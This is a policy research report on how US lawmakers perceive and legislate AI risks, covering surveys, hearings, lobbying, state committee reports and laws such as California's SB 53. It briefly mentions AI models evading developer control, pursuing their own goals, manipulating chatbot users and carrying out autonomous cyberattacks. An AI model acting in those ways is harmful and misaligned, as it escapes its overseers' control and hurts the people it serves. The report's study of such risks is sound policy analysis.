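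The frames have changed too. Schiff notes that a separate "AI safety" frame, which includes existential risk, has become more common in the 2020s. Competition was the rarest frame in his data, but Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) describes it as popular with both parties. The public probably didn't start this interest in competition. Senator Ted Cruz was already warning in 2016 about losing leadership in AI to China, and Schiff found almost no sign that public tweets affected how often Congress talked about competition.

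No one appears to have published a repeat of Schiff's test using data from after ChatGPT's release. A 2026 conference paper, *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, examines how presidents and Congress talk about AI but does not include the public. The closest evidence comes from Sweden. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) studied 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31, people from companies 15, and politicians 14.

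Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that academics led the debate, which supports the view that experts set the agenda. But opinion pages favor people with expertise, and the study didn't test whether politicians followed what the academics wrote. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that in the 1980s and 1990s, Swedish voters adopted their parties' politicians' views on computers and robots, rather than the other way round.

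A repeat of the study in the United States would have many more congressional tweets to analyze, but it would also have to separate the influence of public opinion from that of more events. In 2026, for example, voters and lawmakers learned of the same cyber incidents, which *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) links to new proposals from both parties.

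## What else shapes how lawmakers understand AI?

Lawmakers hear about AI from advocates, scientists and companies as well as from voters, and many now use chatbots in their own work. In one large experiment, state legislators showed as much interest in stories about AI as in technical facts. When lawmakers write laws, they often settle on whichever version of a problem can win enough votes. Privacy tends to win votes, and it is the subject on which state legislators and local officials most often want new rules. Researchers have rarely asked either group about losing control of AI.

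### Stories and facts by email

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff tested what gets legislators' attention. They worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, more than 7,300, and published the results in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* (2023).

The researchers wrote six emails and randomly assigned one to each office. Some told a story, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest only described the think tank. Each email also framed the issue as either ethics or economic and technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Another was about growing competition between the United States and China.

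An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for state legislators. Compared with the plain description of the think tank, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethics frame attracted as much interest as the competition frame, regardless of the lawmaker's party.

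These are relative increases, which can sound larger than they are. If 3 in 100 offices responded to the plain email, for example, a 34% increase would mean that about 4 in 100 responded to a story. The plain email was also a weak baseline, because it offered little more than a link to the think tank's website.

A click shows only that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was curious, not that the legislator believed the story, came to think of AI differently or voted differently. An experiment that the researcher Adam Zelizer describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* came closer to measuring influence on lawmaking. He met about 75 legislators in a Southern state and briefed each on four real bills, drawn at random from a set of 16, so that he could check whether a briefing changed a legislator's position on a bill. Nobody appears to have done the same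 with bills on privacy and on loss of control.

The emails didn't compare those two risks either. The Williams story is about surveillance and wrongful arrest, and it has a named victim. Campaigners who feared loss of control had no such story in 2021, so they had to rely on arguments about the future. The incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026 gave them real events to describe, which may have helped them if stories work as well as this experiment suggests.

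Legislators engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI. Advocates may therefore have the most influence where legislators have time to read their emails but have not yet decided what AI policy is about.

Schiff (2022) concludes in his dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI*, that the American AI agenda remains "primarily expert-driven". This is compatible with stories working as well as technical information, because experts and advocates usually tell the stories. His conclusion that the public has little influence on ethics is less secure, since it relies on the kind of tweet data that could not settle the question.

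### What state legislators said they wanted

The two researchers followed up with a survey, which they analyzed with the political scientist Robin Jacobson. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, collected in late 2021 and early 2022. Privacy laws had the most support (64%), followed by laws requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products (45%).

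Legislators of both parties held similar views on privacy and on ethical risks in general. They disagreed much more about the police, the military and the role of government.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support legislation on privacy | 70% | 61% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: personalized recommendations | 53% | 48% |
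| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automation of jobs | 30% | 18% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: police use of AI | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |

Autonomous weapons are the topic in these results closest to loss of control, but a legislator could oppose them for fear of civilian deaths without expecting anyone to lose control of them.

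Only about 2% of legislators took part. Even if the 129 were a random sample, the 64% figure would have a margin of error of about eight points. The sample was probably not random, because offices with an interest in AI had more reason to reply. Many respondents may also have just read one of the experimental emails, some of which were about facial recognition. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, though weighting the parties correctly raises support on the privacy question only from 64% to about 65%.

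The figures for privacy and risk assessments add up to more than 100% because legislators could support several kinds of law at once. The survey therefore has the same limit as polls that let voters rate every risk. It shows that many legislators would vote for a privacy law, but not whether they would spend scarce time on one.

The researchers also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and members of the public somewhat higher. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical and social questions, however, both parties put academics second on average. Legislators may not actually listen to these groups in the order they ranked them.

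### Choosing a problem that can pass

Legislators can present a bill in terms other than the danger that prompted it. Jacobson and colleagues show this with a 2019 law from Idaho, the first state to pass a law on AI tools for pretrial risk assessment. Courts use these tools to help decide whether to keep a defendant in jail before trial.

The bill, HB 118, originally required proof that such tools were free of bias. Its supporters told a House committee the software could allow racial discrimination. Representative Hartgen objected that the tools did not consider race or nationality. Mark Manweiler, who represented Idaho's criminal defense lawyers, said bias in software was a theoretical problem, while the existing bail system was already unfair to people without money. He feared the bill would delay bail reform.

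The bill's supporters then changed their argument. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, said the main problem was that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor. After the bill narrowly passed the committee, legislators removed the requirement that tools be free of bias. The remaining bill gave the public a right to inspect the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets, and the legislature passed it unanimously.

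Voters played little visible part in this. Jeff Clayton, who ran a trade group for bail insurance companies, helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. The law restrained software that helps courts release defendants without bail. That software threatens bail insurance companies, whose business depends on defendants having to post bail. Clayton told the committee to require transparency whether or not anyone could solve the problem of racial bias.

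Ideas about AI still mattered in the debate. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over Medicaid decisions that Idaho had made with the help of algorithms, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. Chaney warned that people were growing numb to technology and asked what things would be like in 2054. He was probably alluding to *Minority Report*, a film set that year in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed.

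Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for presenting an issue as part of whichever policy area offers the best chance of success. In Idaho, supporters presented the bill as a matter of government use of technology, where the parties don't have fixed positions, instead of criminal justice, where they do.

Illinois and Colorado followed a similar pattern. In 2019, Illinois legislators from both parties supported a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Its Democratic sponsor appealed to shared worries about surveillance. Two years later, an amendment requiring some employers to report the race of applicants and hires lost the support of a group of Republicans, even though it had no means of enforcement.

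In Colorado, a 2021 bill on discrimination by AI in insurance passed on a party-line vote. The next year, a bill restricting facial recognition won Republican support, although it was tougher in some ways. Its supporters presented it as a matter for schools as well as the police. In the insurance debate, business groups argued against civil rights and consumer groups. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. The bills differed in so many ways that it is hard to say which difference won over the Republicans.

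In all four cases, legislators found it easier to agree on privacy, consent and transparency than on race. Privacy laws may therefore pass because privacy is the version of an AI problem that both parties can accept, whether or not voters rank privacy first. But Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they can't show how often a privacy bill fails. None of their cases shows how a bill on loss of control would fare.

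The Idaho case also shows that counting laws by subject can be misleading. HB 118 would count as a transparency law, even though its supporters first argued for it as a protection against bias.

### Who describes AI to the Senate

Congressional hearings let a small number of people explain AI directly to lawmakers. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony.

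Leach writes that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and at one point counts ten of sixteen. The paper's full list of witnesses shows a narrower majority, 11 of 21. Eight came only from technology companies and three from both industry and research. Another three represented media companies, and the rest were mainly academics and former industry employees.

Leach sorted passages of testimony into themes and found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared:

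- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, hoped that future systems would help with climate change and cancer. Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke of the same benefits with fewer reservations.
- **AI is inevitable.** William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal doubted that a pause in development would ever happen.
- **American AI serves American values.** Witnesses contrasted a market-driven American approach with Chinese state control, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open societies.

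The second idea could weaken the link between fear and policy. Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, yet he did not expect a pause. A legislator who fears loss of control but believes nobody can slow AI down will look for other remedies or give up on the problem.

It is less clear that the senators got these ideas from industry. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally used the same image. Coons also raised Chinese values at the first hearing, while the witness Leach quotes warning against the "Chinese model" did not testify until the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies outside the hearings, but they may equally have got them from newspapers, party colleagues or earlier debates about the internet.

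Leach's method is interpretive, so the results depend on how one researcher read the testimony. This is a good way to learn how an argument works, and a keyword count would probably have missed the link between inevitability and reluctance to regulate. But Leach doesn't report how often each idea came up or how many senators rejected it. The analysis also looked specifically for ideas that drew on visions of technological progress or on industry's view of the public interest, so it was more likely to find those than warnings of catastrophe.

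Researchers can draw different conclusions from the same testimony. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told senators that AI as capable as people could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, and Leach quotes this as a sign that belief in AI's benefits extended beyond industry. But Russell also called that value "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward", which could be a warning about how hard it will be to stop AI development. As Leach notes, Russell and another witness, Yoshua Bengio, had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. A researcher studying fear of uncontrolled AI might have used the same hearings to show that prominent scientists raised it with senators.

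Leach's paper also describes AI models as machines that copy patterns without learning or understanding, and it treats much talk of their future abilities as hype. Someone who thinks of AI as an agent would call different statements "misunderstandings".

Industry may influence how lawmakers define a risk more than whether they notice it. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives consistently presented privacy as a matter of personal choice in more than 15 Senate Commerce Committee hearings between 2015 and 2020. On that view, a company respects people's privacy as long as it asks for their consent. The Illinois law on video interviews fits this view well. A legislature can therefore give privacy a lot of attention and still let companies collect almost anything users agree to.

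Lawmakers also bring up concerns that companies have little reason to raise. At a 2026 House roundtable with AI executives and academics, Representative Yassamin Ansari asked about AI's energy use, its effects on the climate and its role in the war with Iran, according to an article on Rep. Min's office website.

### Lobbyists and campaign money

Companies also contact lawmakers outside public hearings. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Veeraraghavan and Dinesh at Georgetown University, used public data to track AI companies' lobbying meetings and spending, and found evidence of strong industry influence on federal policy. Such data show how much companies lobby, but to measure how much the lobbying changes lawmakers' decisions, researchers would also need to know what lawmakers would have done without it.

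Companies have also sent lobbyists to state legislatures in unprecedented numbers, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy*. Super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, have spent record amounts against state candidates who want stricter AI rules. This pressure can change laws without changing anyone's mental model. A legislator may still believe that AI is dangerous but drop a bill to avoid the risk of facing a well-funded opponent.

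The effect of the money is hard to measure. Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, lost his race for Congress after the industry opposed him, but candidates lose for many reasons. Other legislators may still take the defeat as a warning.

Bores had earlier founded a private group chat in which nine state lawmakers from seven states, none of them Republicans, share bill language and compare what lobbyists tell them. He told Axios that lobbyists were "sometimes saying different things to different people". Bores and his co-sponsor left a weakened section on outside audits out of the RAISE Act, partly because other members of the chat feared that lobbyists would treat it as the most any state should require.

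If lawmakers copy one another's bills, one state's view of AI can spread to others whose voters never asked for it. Similar laws in several states are then weaker evidence of similar public fears, because the laws may all come from the same few people.

Lobbyists seem to think public opinion matters. Orrick's *A Guide to AI Legislative Advocacy*, a 2024 presentation for companies, sorts states by how likely they are to act on AI and explains the large number of AI bills with the line "Just Look at the Polling". The law firm advises on lobbying, so it has a practical reason to understand legislators correctly, but also a reason to make clients feel they need help.

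The AI Policy Institute uses its surveys to press for stricter rules. In January 2026, it polled 2,830 likely voters in House districts. It also polled states with close Senate races, where 55% were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. In the institute's *New Polling*, the head of government affairs at an allied group tells lawmakers that voters want legislation now. Public opinion thus reaches many legislators through organizations that choose the questions and publicize the answers, so a group that wants action on loss of control over AI can ask about that and leave out privacy.

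### Small groups that warn of superintelligence

Both industry and campaign groups lobby lawmakers. ControlAI, a British campaign group, warns that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Fortune (2026) reported that by July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers supported the group's campaign to have the government recognize superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

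ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. Only about three ControlAI employees worked directly on persuading UK lawmakers. They met politicians and asked them to sign a statement, and two debates in the House of Lords followed. In one debate, in January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech (Hansard, 2026).

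ControlAI also helps write legislation. It drafted a bill against superintelligence that a Labour MP introduced, although Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills rarely become law. ControlAI also advised on an amendment that would let the government order data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. A cross-party group of MPs then proposed adding it to a cybersecurity bill.

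This is good evidence that a few people can get lawmakers to pay more attention to loss of control without first persuading the wider public, but weaker evidence that they changed lawmakers' minds. ControlAI approached politicians without random assignment, so those who agreed to a meeting may already have been worried. Signing is also much less politically risky than voting against one's own party.

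*The State AI Policy Forum* (Kshirsagar, 2025) describes state legislators who are trying to find out what AI does, often caught between industry lobbyists who say that regulation would do harm and advocates who warn of its dangers. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started the forum in September 2025 to brief legislators and their staff on neutral ground.

### What officials believe

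*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) is the largest survey of elected officials, covering 524 county, city and township officials in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. Asked about the years from 2025 to 2050, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 64% expected it to reduce data security. Stricter data privacy rules were the most popular policy (80% in favor), ahead of job retraining (76%) and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%).

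The support for privacy rules suggests that most officials who expect more surveillance object to it, though some may welcome cameras that help the police. Local officials thus resemble the state legislators and the voters who put privacy near the top. The main findings don't cover loss of control, so they can't show where it would rank.

Support for government regulation of AI among these officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Public concern about AI rose in the same period, according to Pew's polls. Voters may have influenced the officials, but the release of ChatGPT could have alarmed both groups. In the same survey of officials, 52% did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI. Officials who feel uninformed may be especially open to the views of whoever explains AI to them first.

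Some lawmakers now get explanations from AI itself. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) reported that in a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, 27% said AI informed their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025. That put AI level with experts and web searches. Regular use might encourage lawmakers to see AI as a tool, but it could also show them its mistakes firsthand.

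A March poll of 40 Ohio legislators fits the first possibility. Most used AI in their work and thought it made them more efficient, according to Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026). Only one (3%) thought people should avoid AI. But legislators who already liked AI were probably more willing to use it.

Surveys of congressional staff have asked more about who should regulate AI than about what could go wrong. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of aides in an early 2026 CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties. In Punchbowl News' April survey, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 11% thought a federal AI framework was likely to pass before the current Congress ended, while 43% expected protections for children online to pass. Supporters of an AI rule would therefore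 have good reason to present it as a child safety measure.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 national security specialists between April 30 and July 15, 2026, for *AI and the Future of National Security*. Most (87%) had worked for the US government, some of them in Congress. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

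Even so, loss of control was not the threat they chose most often. When they picked the three greatest threats from advanced AI, 72% included misuse by adversaries, 51% included automated disinformation, and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI, which is partly a worry about human autonomy. American voters also fear people who misuse AI more than autonomous agents.

The specialists differed from local officials on surveillance. Nearly all the specialists (96%) said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, but only 52% supported a ban on AI in mass surveillance, the least popular of the proposed limits. This may be because people who have worked in intelligence or defense see surveillance as a useful tool, while local officials think more about the people being watched.

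An obvious weakness of the survey is that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on loss of control, supported it and helped launch the project. The participants were also not a random sample of officials, and more than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. But they all answered before companies disclosed the cyber incidents of late July, so those disclosures can't explain their concern.

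Lawmakers who believe in very capable AI still focus on different risks. *What Washington Says About AGI* counts roughly 20 members of Congress, fewer than one in 25, who take seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Among them, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Bill Foster worry about safety, while Senator Chris Murphy focuses more on lost jobs and spiritual effects. Representative Rick Crawford also expects such AI but worries only that China will build it first.

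## Which AI risks do US laws and official reports address?

Official documents in the United States mention privacy far more often than AI systems that pursue their own goals. Of 18 reports by state AI committees, eight named a risk to privacy and none named AI pursuing its own goals. Yet few state AI laws are mainly about data privacy, and most deal with deepfakes, the government's own use of AI, or consumer protection. California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at preventing catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI models.

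### What state committees wrote

Many states set up a committee to study AI before they legislate. The committees' reports show which risks lawmakers and their advisers were considering, including some that never made it into law. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) looked for such committees in all 50 states and found them in 31. Eighteen states had published at least one report. Most of the reports came out in 2023 or 2024, and they ranged from 5 to 100 pages.

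The researchers compared these reports with the AI Risk Repository, a list of more than 700 risks that a team at MIT compiled from 65 research documents and sorted into 24 categories. One researcher matched each risk in the state reports to one or more of the categories, counting a passing mention as much as a whole chapter. Only explicit risks counted, so a warning that personal data might leak qualified, but a statement that data privacy is important did not.

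Privacy appeared in 44% of the state reports and 59% of the research documents. Loss of human agency and autonomy appeared in 5% of the reports (one of the 18) and 33% of the research documents. AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values appeared in none of the reports and 48% of the research documents. If the committees had mentioned conflicting goals as often as researchers did, about nine of the 18 reports would have included them, so their absence is very unlikely to be due to chance.

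The committees mentioned privacy somewhat less often than researchers did, although a gap of about three reports could easily be chance. They were more likely than researchers to mention AI that works worse for some groups than for others (50% against 17%) and a lack of transparency (50% against 33%). In many reports, they connected the two, arguing that more transparency would help people detect bias.

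The result for transparency is weak. The researchers flagged even differences small enough for chance alone to produce about one time in five, so a few of the 24 categories were likely to be flagged by luck. The gaps for unequal performance and for conflicting goals are much larger.

The paper also gives the share of state reports that address cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm as 13% in the text but 16% in the table. The table is probably right, because three reports out of 18 is 16.7% and no whole number of reports comes to 13%. Both figures are far below the 57% in the research.

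The MIT categories do not exactly match privacy and loss of control. Large-scale surveillance is in the same category as disinformation, and half the state reports mentioned something in that category, so more than eight reports may have discussed privacy in the broad sense. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" is mostly about people losing their own autonomy, for example by handing important decisions to software. The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment).

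### Why no committee mentioned misalignment

Several committees wanted people to stay in charge of AI but did not describe what might happen otherwise. Georgia's committee recommended keeping a human involved in AI decisions in sensitive sectors, New Jersey's told agencies to keep people actively involved, and Washington's wanted humans to retain "appropriate human agency and oversight". The researchers counted only explicit risks, so a call for human control did not count by itself.

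Some committees also had narrow assignments. Wisconsin's was about the workforce, Oregon's was to define terms for legislation, and South Dakota's covered children's internet access as well as AI. A task force on jobs has little reason to discuss an AI system that seeks power, whatever its members believe about AI.

The committees also examined AI's potential benefits to their states more thoroughly than its risks. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For health care, they scored 23 on benefits and 17 on risks. Several reports discussed the benefits of AI for farming, but none mentioned a risk in that area.

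Industry played a large part in some of this work. Of the 35 outside contributors to New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and three from civic groups. The study did not test whether committees with more industry advisers left out more risks, so it can't show that companies caused the omissions.

The reports also give some evidence of lawmakers' mental models. Illinois's committee compared generative AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, and Massachusetts's compared AI to the space race. Migineishvili and colleagues suggest that such comparisons could steer policy. A legislator who thinks of AI as another internet might start with consumer rights and data protection, while one who thinks of a space race might start with research money and the military. Nobody has tested this on the committees. But engines and space races do not have goals, so people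 who think of AI in these ways would have little reason to worry about misalignment.

### Should the committees have matched the researchers?

The research and the reports had different purposes, so the research is a poor standard for judging the reports. The MIT team chose its 65 documents because they classify AI risks, so those documents name many. The committees were looking for economic opportunities and better public services as well as risks. Migineishvili and colleagues call the comparison asymmetric and say that neither side's view is ideal.

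Counting mentions of a risk doesn't show how likely or serious it is. Someone listing risks may include a remote danger for completeness, and others may copy it into later lists. State governments also have less say over some dangers than others, since they license doctors and run schools but do not control weapons programs.

Migineishvili and colleagues describe the dangers that committees neglected as unlikely, but their data can't show that. After the cyber incidents of summer 2026, it is hard to call cyberattacks unlikely.

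### A language model reads a thousand documents

A larger project has used the same list of risks to classify laws, bills, regulations and standards. The MIT AI Risk Initiative worked with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which keeps an archive of such documents called AGORA. Reading them all by hand would have taken too long, so the researchers turned to language models. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used it to classify more than 950 documents. In April, CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an expansion to more than 1,000 documents.

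The model scored each document from 1 to 3 for each risk. A document scored 1 if it did not mention the risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out specific measures, usually in at least a paragraph.

The documents most often covered security flaws in AI systems, governance failures, unreliable AI, privacy, and lack of transparency. They least often covered the welfare of AI systems, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and creativity, concentration of power, and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that documents may favor risks that fit established regulatory concepts, such as privacy.

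*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for the 684 federal documents in the archive dated from January 2020 to January 20, 2026. The table shows them alongside the state reports and the research.

| Risk | State committee reports (Migineishvili and colleagues) | Research documents (Migineishvili and colleagues) | Federal documents (Hung and colleagues) |
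|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 16% | 37% | 49% |
| Privacy | 44% | 59% | 27% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% | 24% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 50% | 51% | 19% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% | 18% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 50% | 17% | 12% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 5% | 33% | 9% |
| AI pursuing its own conflicting goals | 0% | 48% | 6% |
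| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% | 5% |

The state and federal columns are only roughly comparable, because a person classified the state reports and a language model classified the federal documents. Even so, state committees warned about inequality or worse jobs far more often (8 of 18) than federal documents did (36 of 684).

Federal documents mentioned privacy almost five times as often as misalignment, the risk of AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones (184 documents against 38). For each risk, about 26% of the documents that mentioned it set out specific measures. The misalignment figure rests on only ten documents, but the similar rates suggest that misalignment gets less attention mainly because fewer documents mention it.

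These figures have several weaknesses. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tended to give too much credit to documents that used governance language. The researchers have relied on spot checks to correct mistakes, and the initiative's staff say a systematic validation study is still under way. In the federal figures, a minor bill also counts as much as a major executive order, and many of the bills never became law.

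AGORA generally leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it, so it understates how much American law protects privacy. For example, a hospital that feeds patient records to a chatbot has to follow medical privacy law, which Congress wrote long before chatbots existed. AGORA probably understates protection against misalignment much less, because few older laws deal with software that pursues its own goals.

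Most documents in the archive are federal, so its rankings largely reflect federal concerns. National security came up in 415 of the 684 documents that Hung and colleagues studied, which may be one reason security flaws rank first. The rankings are a much weaker guide to the concerns of the states, which have passed most of the country's binding rules on AI.

### What states have enacted

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) sorted 276 AI-related state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025 into categories, and a law can appear in more than one. He works for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life.

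| Subject (Hayden) | Laws |
|---|---|
| Government use of AI, including committees to study it | 85 |
| Deepfakes | 82 |
| Consumer protection | 69 |
| Education | 46 |
| Budgets | 43 |
| Health care | 25 |
| Economic development | 20 |
| Contracts, rights to one's likeness, and legal personhood | 17 |

The consumer protection laws included 26 on automated decisions and discrimination, 19 on transparency, 10 on chatbots and five on data privacy. Only 33 of the 276 laws (12%) placed specific duties on the companies that develop or use AI. Many of the others provided funding, set up a committee or punished people who misuse AI, for example to make sexual images of children.

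Counts of state AI laws passed in a single year vary with which laws the counter includes. For 2025, *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, by the legislation tracker MultiState, reports 144 laws, 67 of them on deepfakes, while *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports 159. MultiState counted 1,208 AI bills that year, so about one in eight became law.

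States had enacted another 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026, along with 28 on data centers. Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found the most activity on companion chatbots, with 14 new laws. At least six laws restricted health insurers' use of AI. Broad protections against discrimination by algorithms nearly disappeared, and Colorado greatly narrowed the best-known one before it took effect. Half of the state committees had warned about unequal performance, so risks that featured prominently in the reports did not always lead to laws.

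Companion chatbots are programs designed to maintain a relationship with the user. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) uses a narrower definition and counts 12 states with laws on these chatbots, including two from 2025. The laws typically require companies to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, protect children, and respond when a user is in crisis. They treat the chatbot as something that can manipulate a person, which is closer to an agent than a tool, but they address dangers to individual users.

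### Where the privacy laws went

Only five of the 276 laws are counted as data privacy laws, although Americans rate that risk highest. The number is low partly because some laws that protect privacy are counted under other categories. Hayden lists seven laws on police use of facial recognition under government use. A Utah law that stops companies from selling what people tell a mental health chatbot appears under chatbots. Connecticut and Minnesota laws that let people opt out of companies using their data to profile them for important decisions also appear under discrimination.

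States have also passed dozens of general privacy laws (Lima-Strong, 2025, *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate*). Many of them apply to AI companies but don't mention AI, so none of these counts include them. A legislator responding to voters' fears about AI and privacy might simply strengthen one of those laws.

A few state laws directly address the idea of AI as an agent and reject some of its legal implications. Utah and California do not let companies escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. North Dakota and Utah have changed their legal definitions of a person to exclude AI. Most Americans say that generative AI should be held responsible for its decisions, but these legislatures kept the responsibility with people and companies.

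### Laws against catastrophic harm

California's SB 1047, the first major state bill on catastrophic harm from advanced AI, would have required companies to test their most advanced models for safety before release. The legislature passed it in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes then wrote the RAISE Act to avoid the provisions of SB 1047 that had drawn the most opposition. After New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, the sponsor of SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener, added similar provisions to a more modest California bill, SB 53. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law that year.

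California's SB 53 requires developers of advanced models to publish their safety protocols, assess catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. These duties took effect in January 2026, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition to state-level laws*. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It lists several ways this could happen, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. The law therefore names loss of control as a risk, even though the state's 2023 report on generative AI, like the other 17 reports, did not mention AI pursuing its own goals.

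The RAISE Act has similar aims. According to Hayden, the version that the legislature first passed required developers to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated changes before the law was final, so its current terms differ. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker, a compliance website.

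Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that also requires yearly outside audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. These laws mostly require companies to explain how they manage the danger and to report when something goes wrong. They are much less strict than the ban on smarter-than-human AI that most Americans supported in 2023.

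It is hard to find evidence that public opinion shaped these laws. In Lima-Strong's interview, Babwah Brennen said that Wiener credited an expert working group's findings when he strengthened SB 53. Babwah Brennen thought the RAISE Act's success had also encouraged Wiener. The poll for Bores's group came in 2026, after his bill had become law.

Voters may still have influenced legislators indirectly. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Lima-Strong that state legislators had fought a proposed federal moratorium on their AI laws because "they know that these issues matter to their constituents." But she was speaking of state AI laws in general, most of which address other issues.

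### How well do the laws match the public's fears?

Hayden argues that state laws reveal what Americans want, including transparency, safety and accountability. He concedes that lobbying also affects which bills pass, but says the laws still reflect public preferences to a meaningful degree. He may be right, but the laws can't be evidence for this, because testing it requires a separate measure of public preferences, such as polls.

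US laws best match the concerns people report in polls when the harm is visible and has an obvious victim. Americans worry a great deal about misinformation and children's safety online, and states have passed many laws on deepfakes and chatbots. Opposition to local data centers grew in 2026, and so did the number of states that restrict them. Laws match concerns about privacy reasonably well if we count general privacy laws, but poorly if we count only laws about AI.

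The clearest mismatch between public concern and state law is over jobs. Jobs rank near the top of almost every poll, and eight of the 18 committees raised inequality or worse jobs, but states have done little to limit automation. They have mostly paid for training, such as an academy in Baltimore that teaches manufacturing workers to use AI machines. New York passed a rare exception, which AEI describes as treating AI as a labor issue. The law prevents state agencies from using AI to displace their workers, but it doesn't cover private-sector workers. Legislators may fear driving away employers, or they may not know what law would help.

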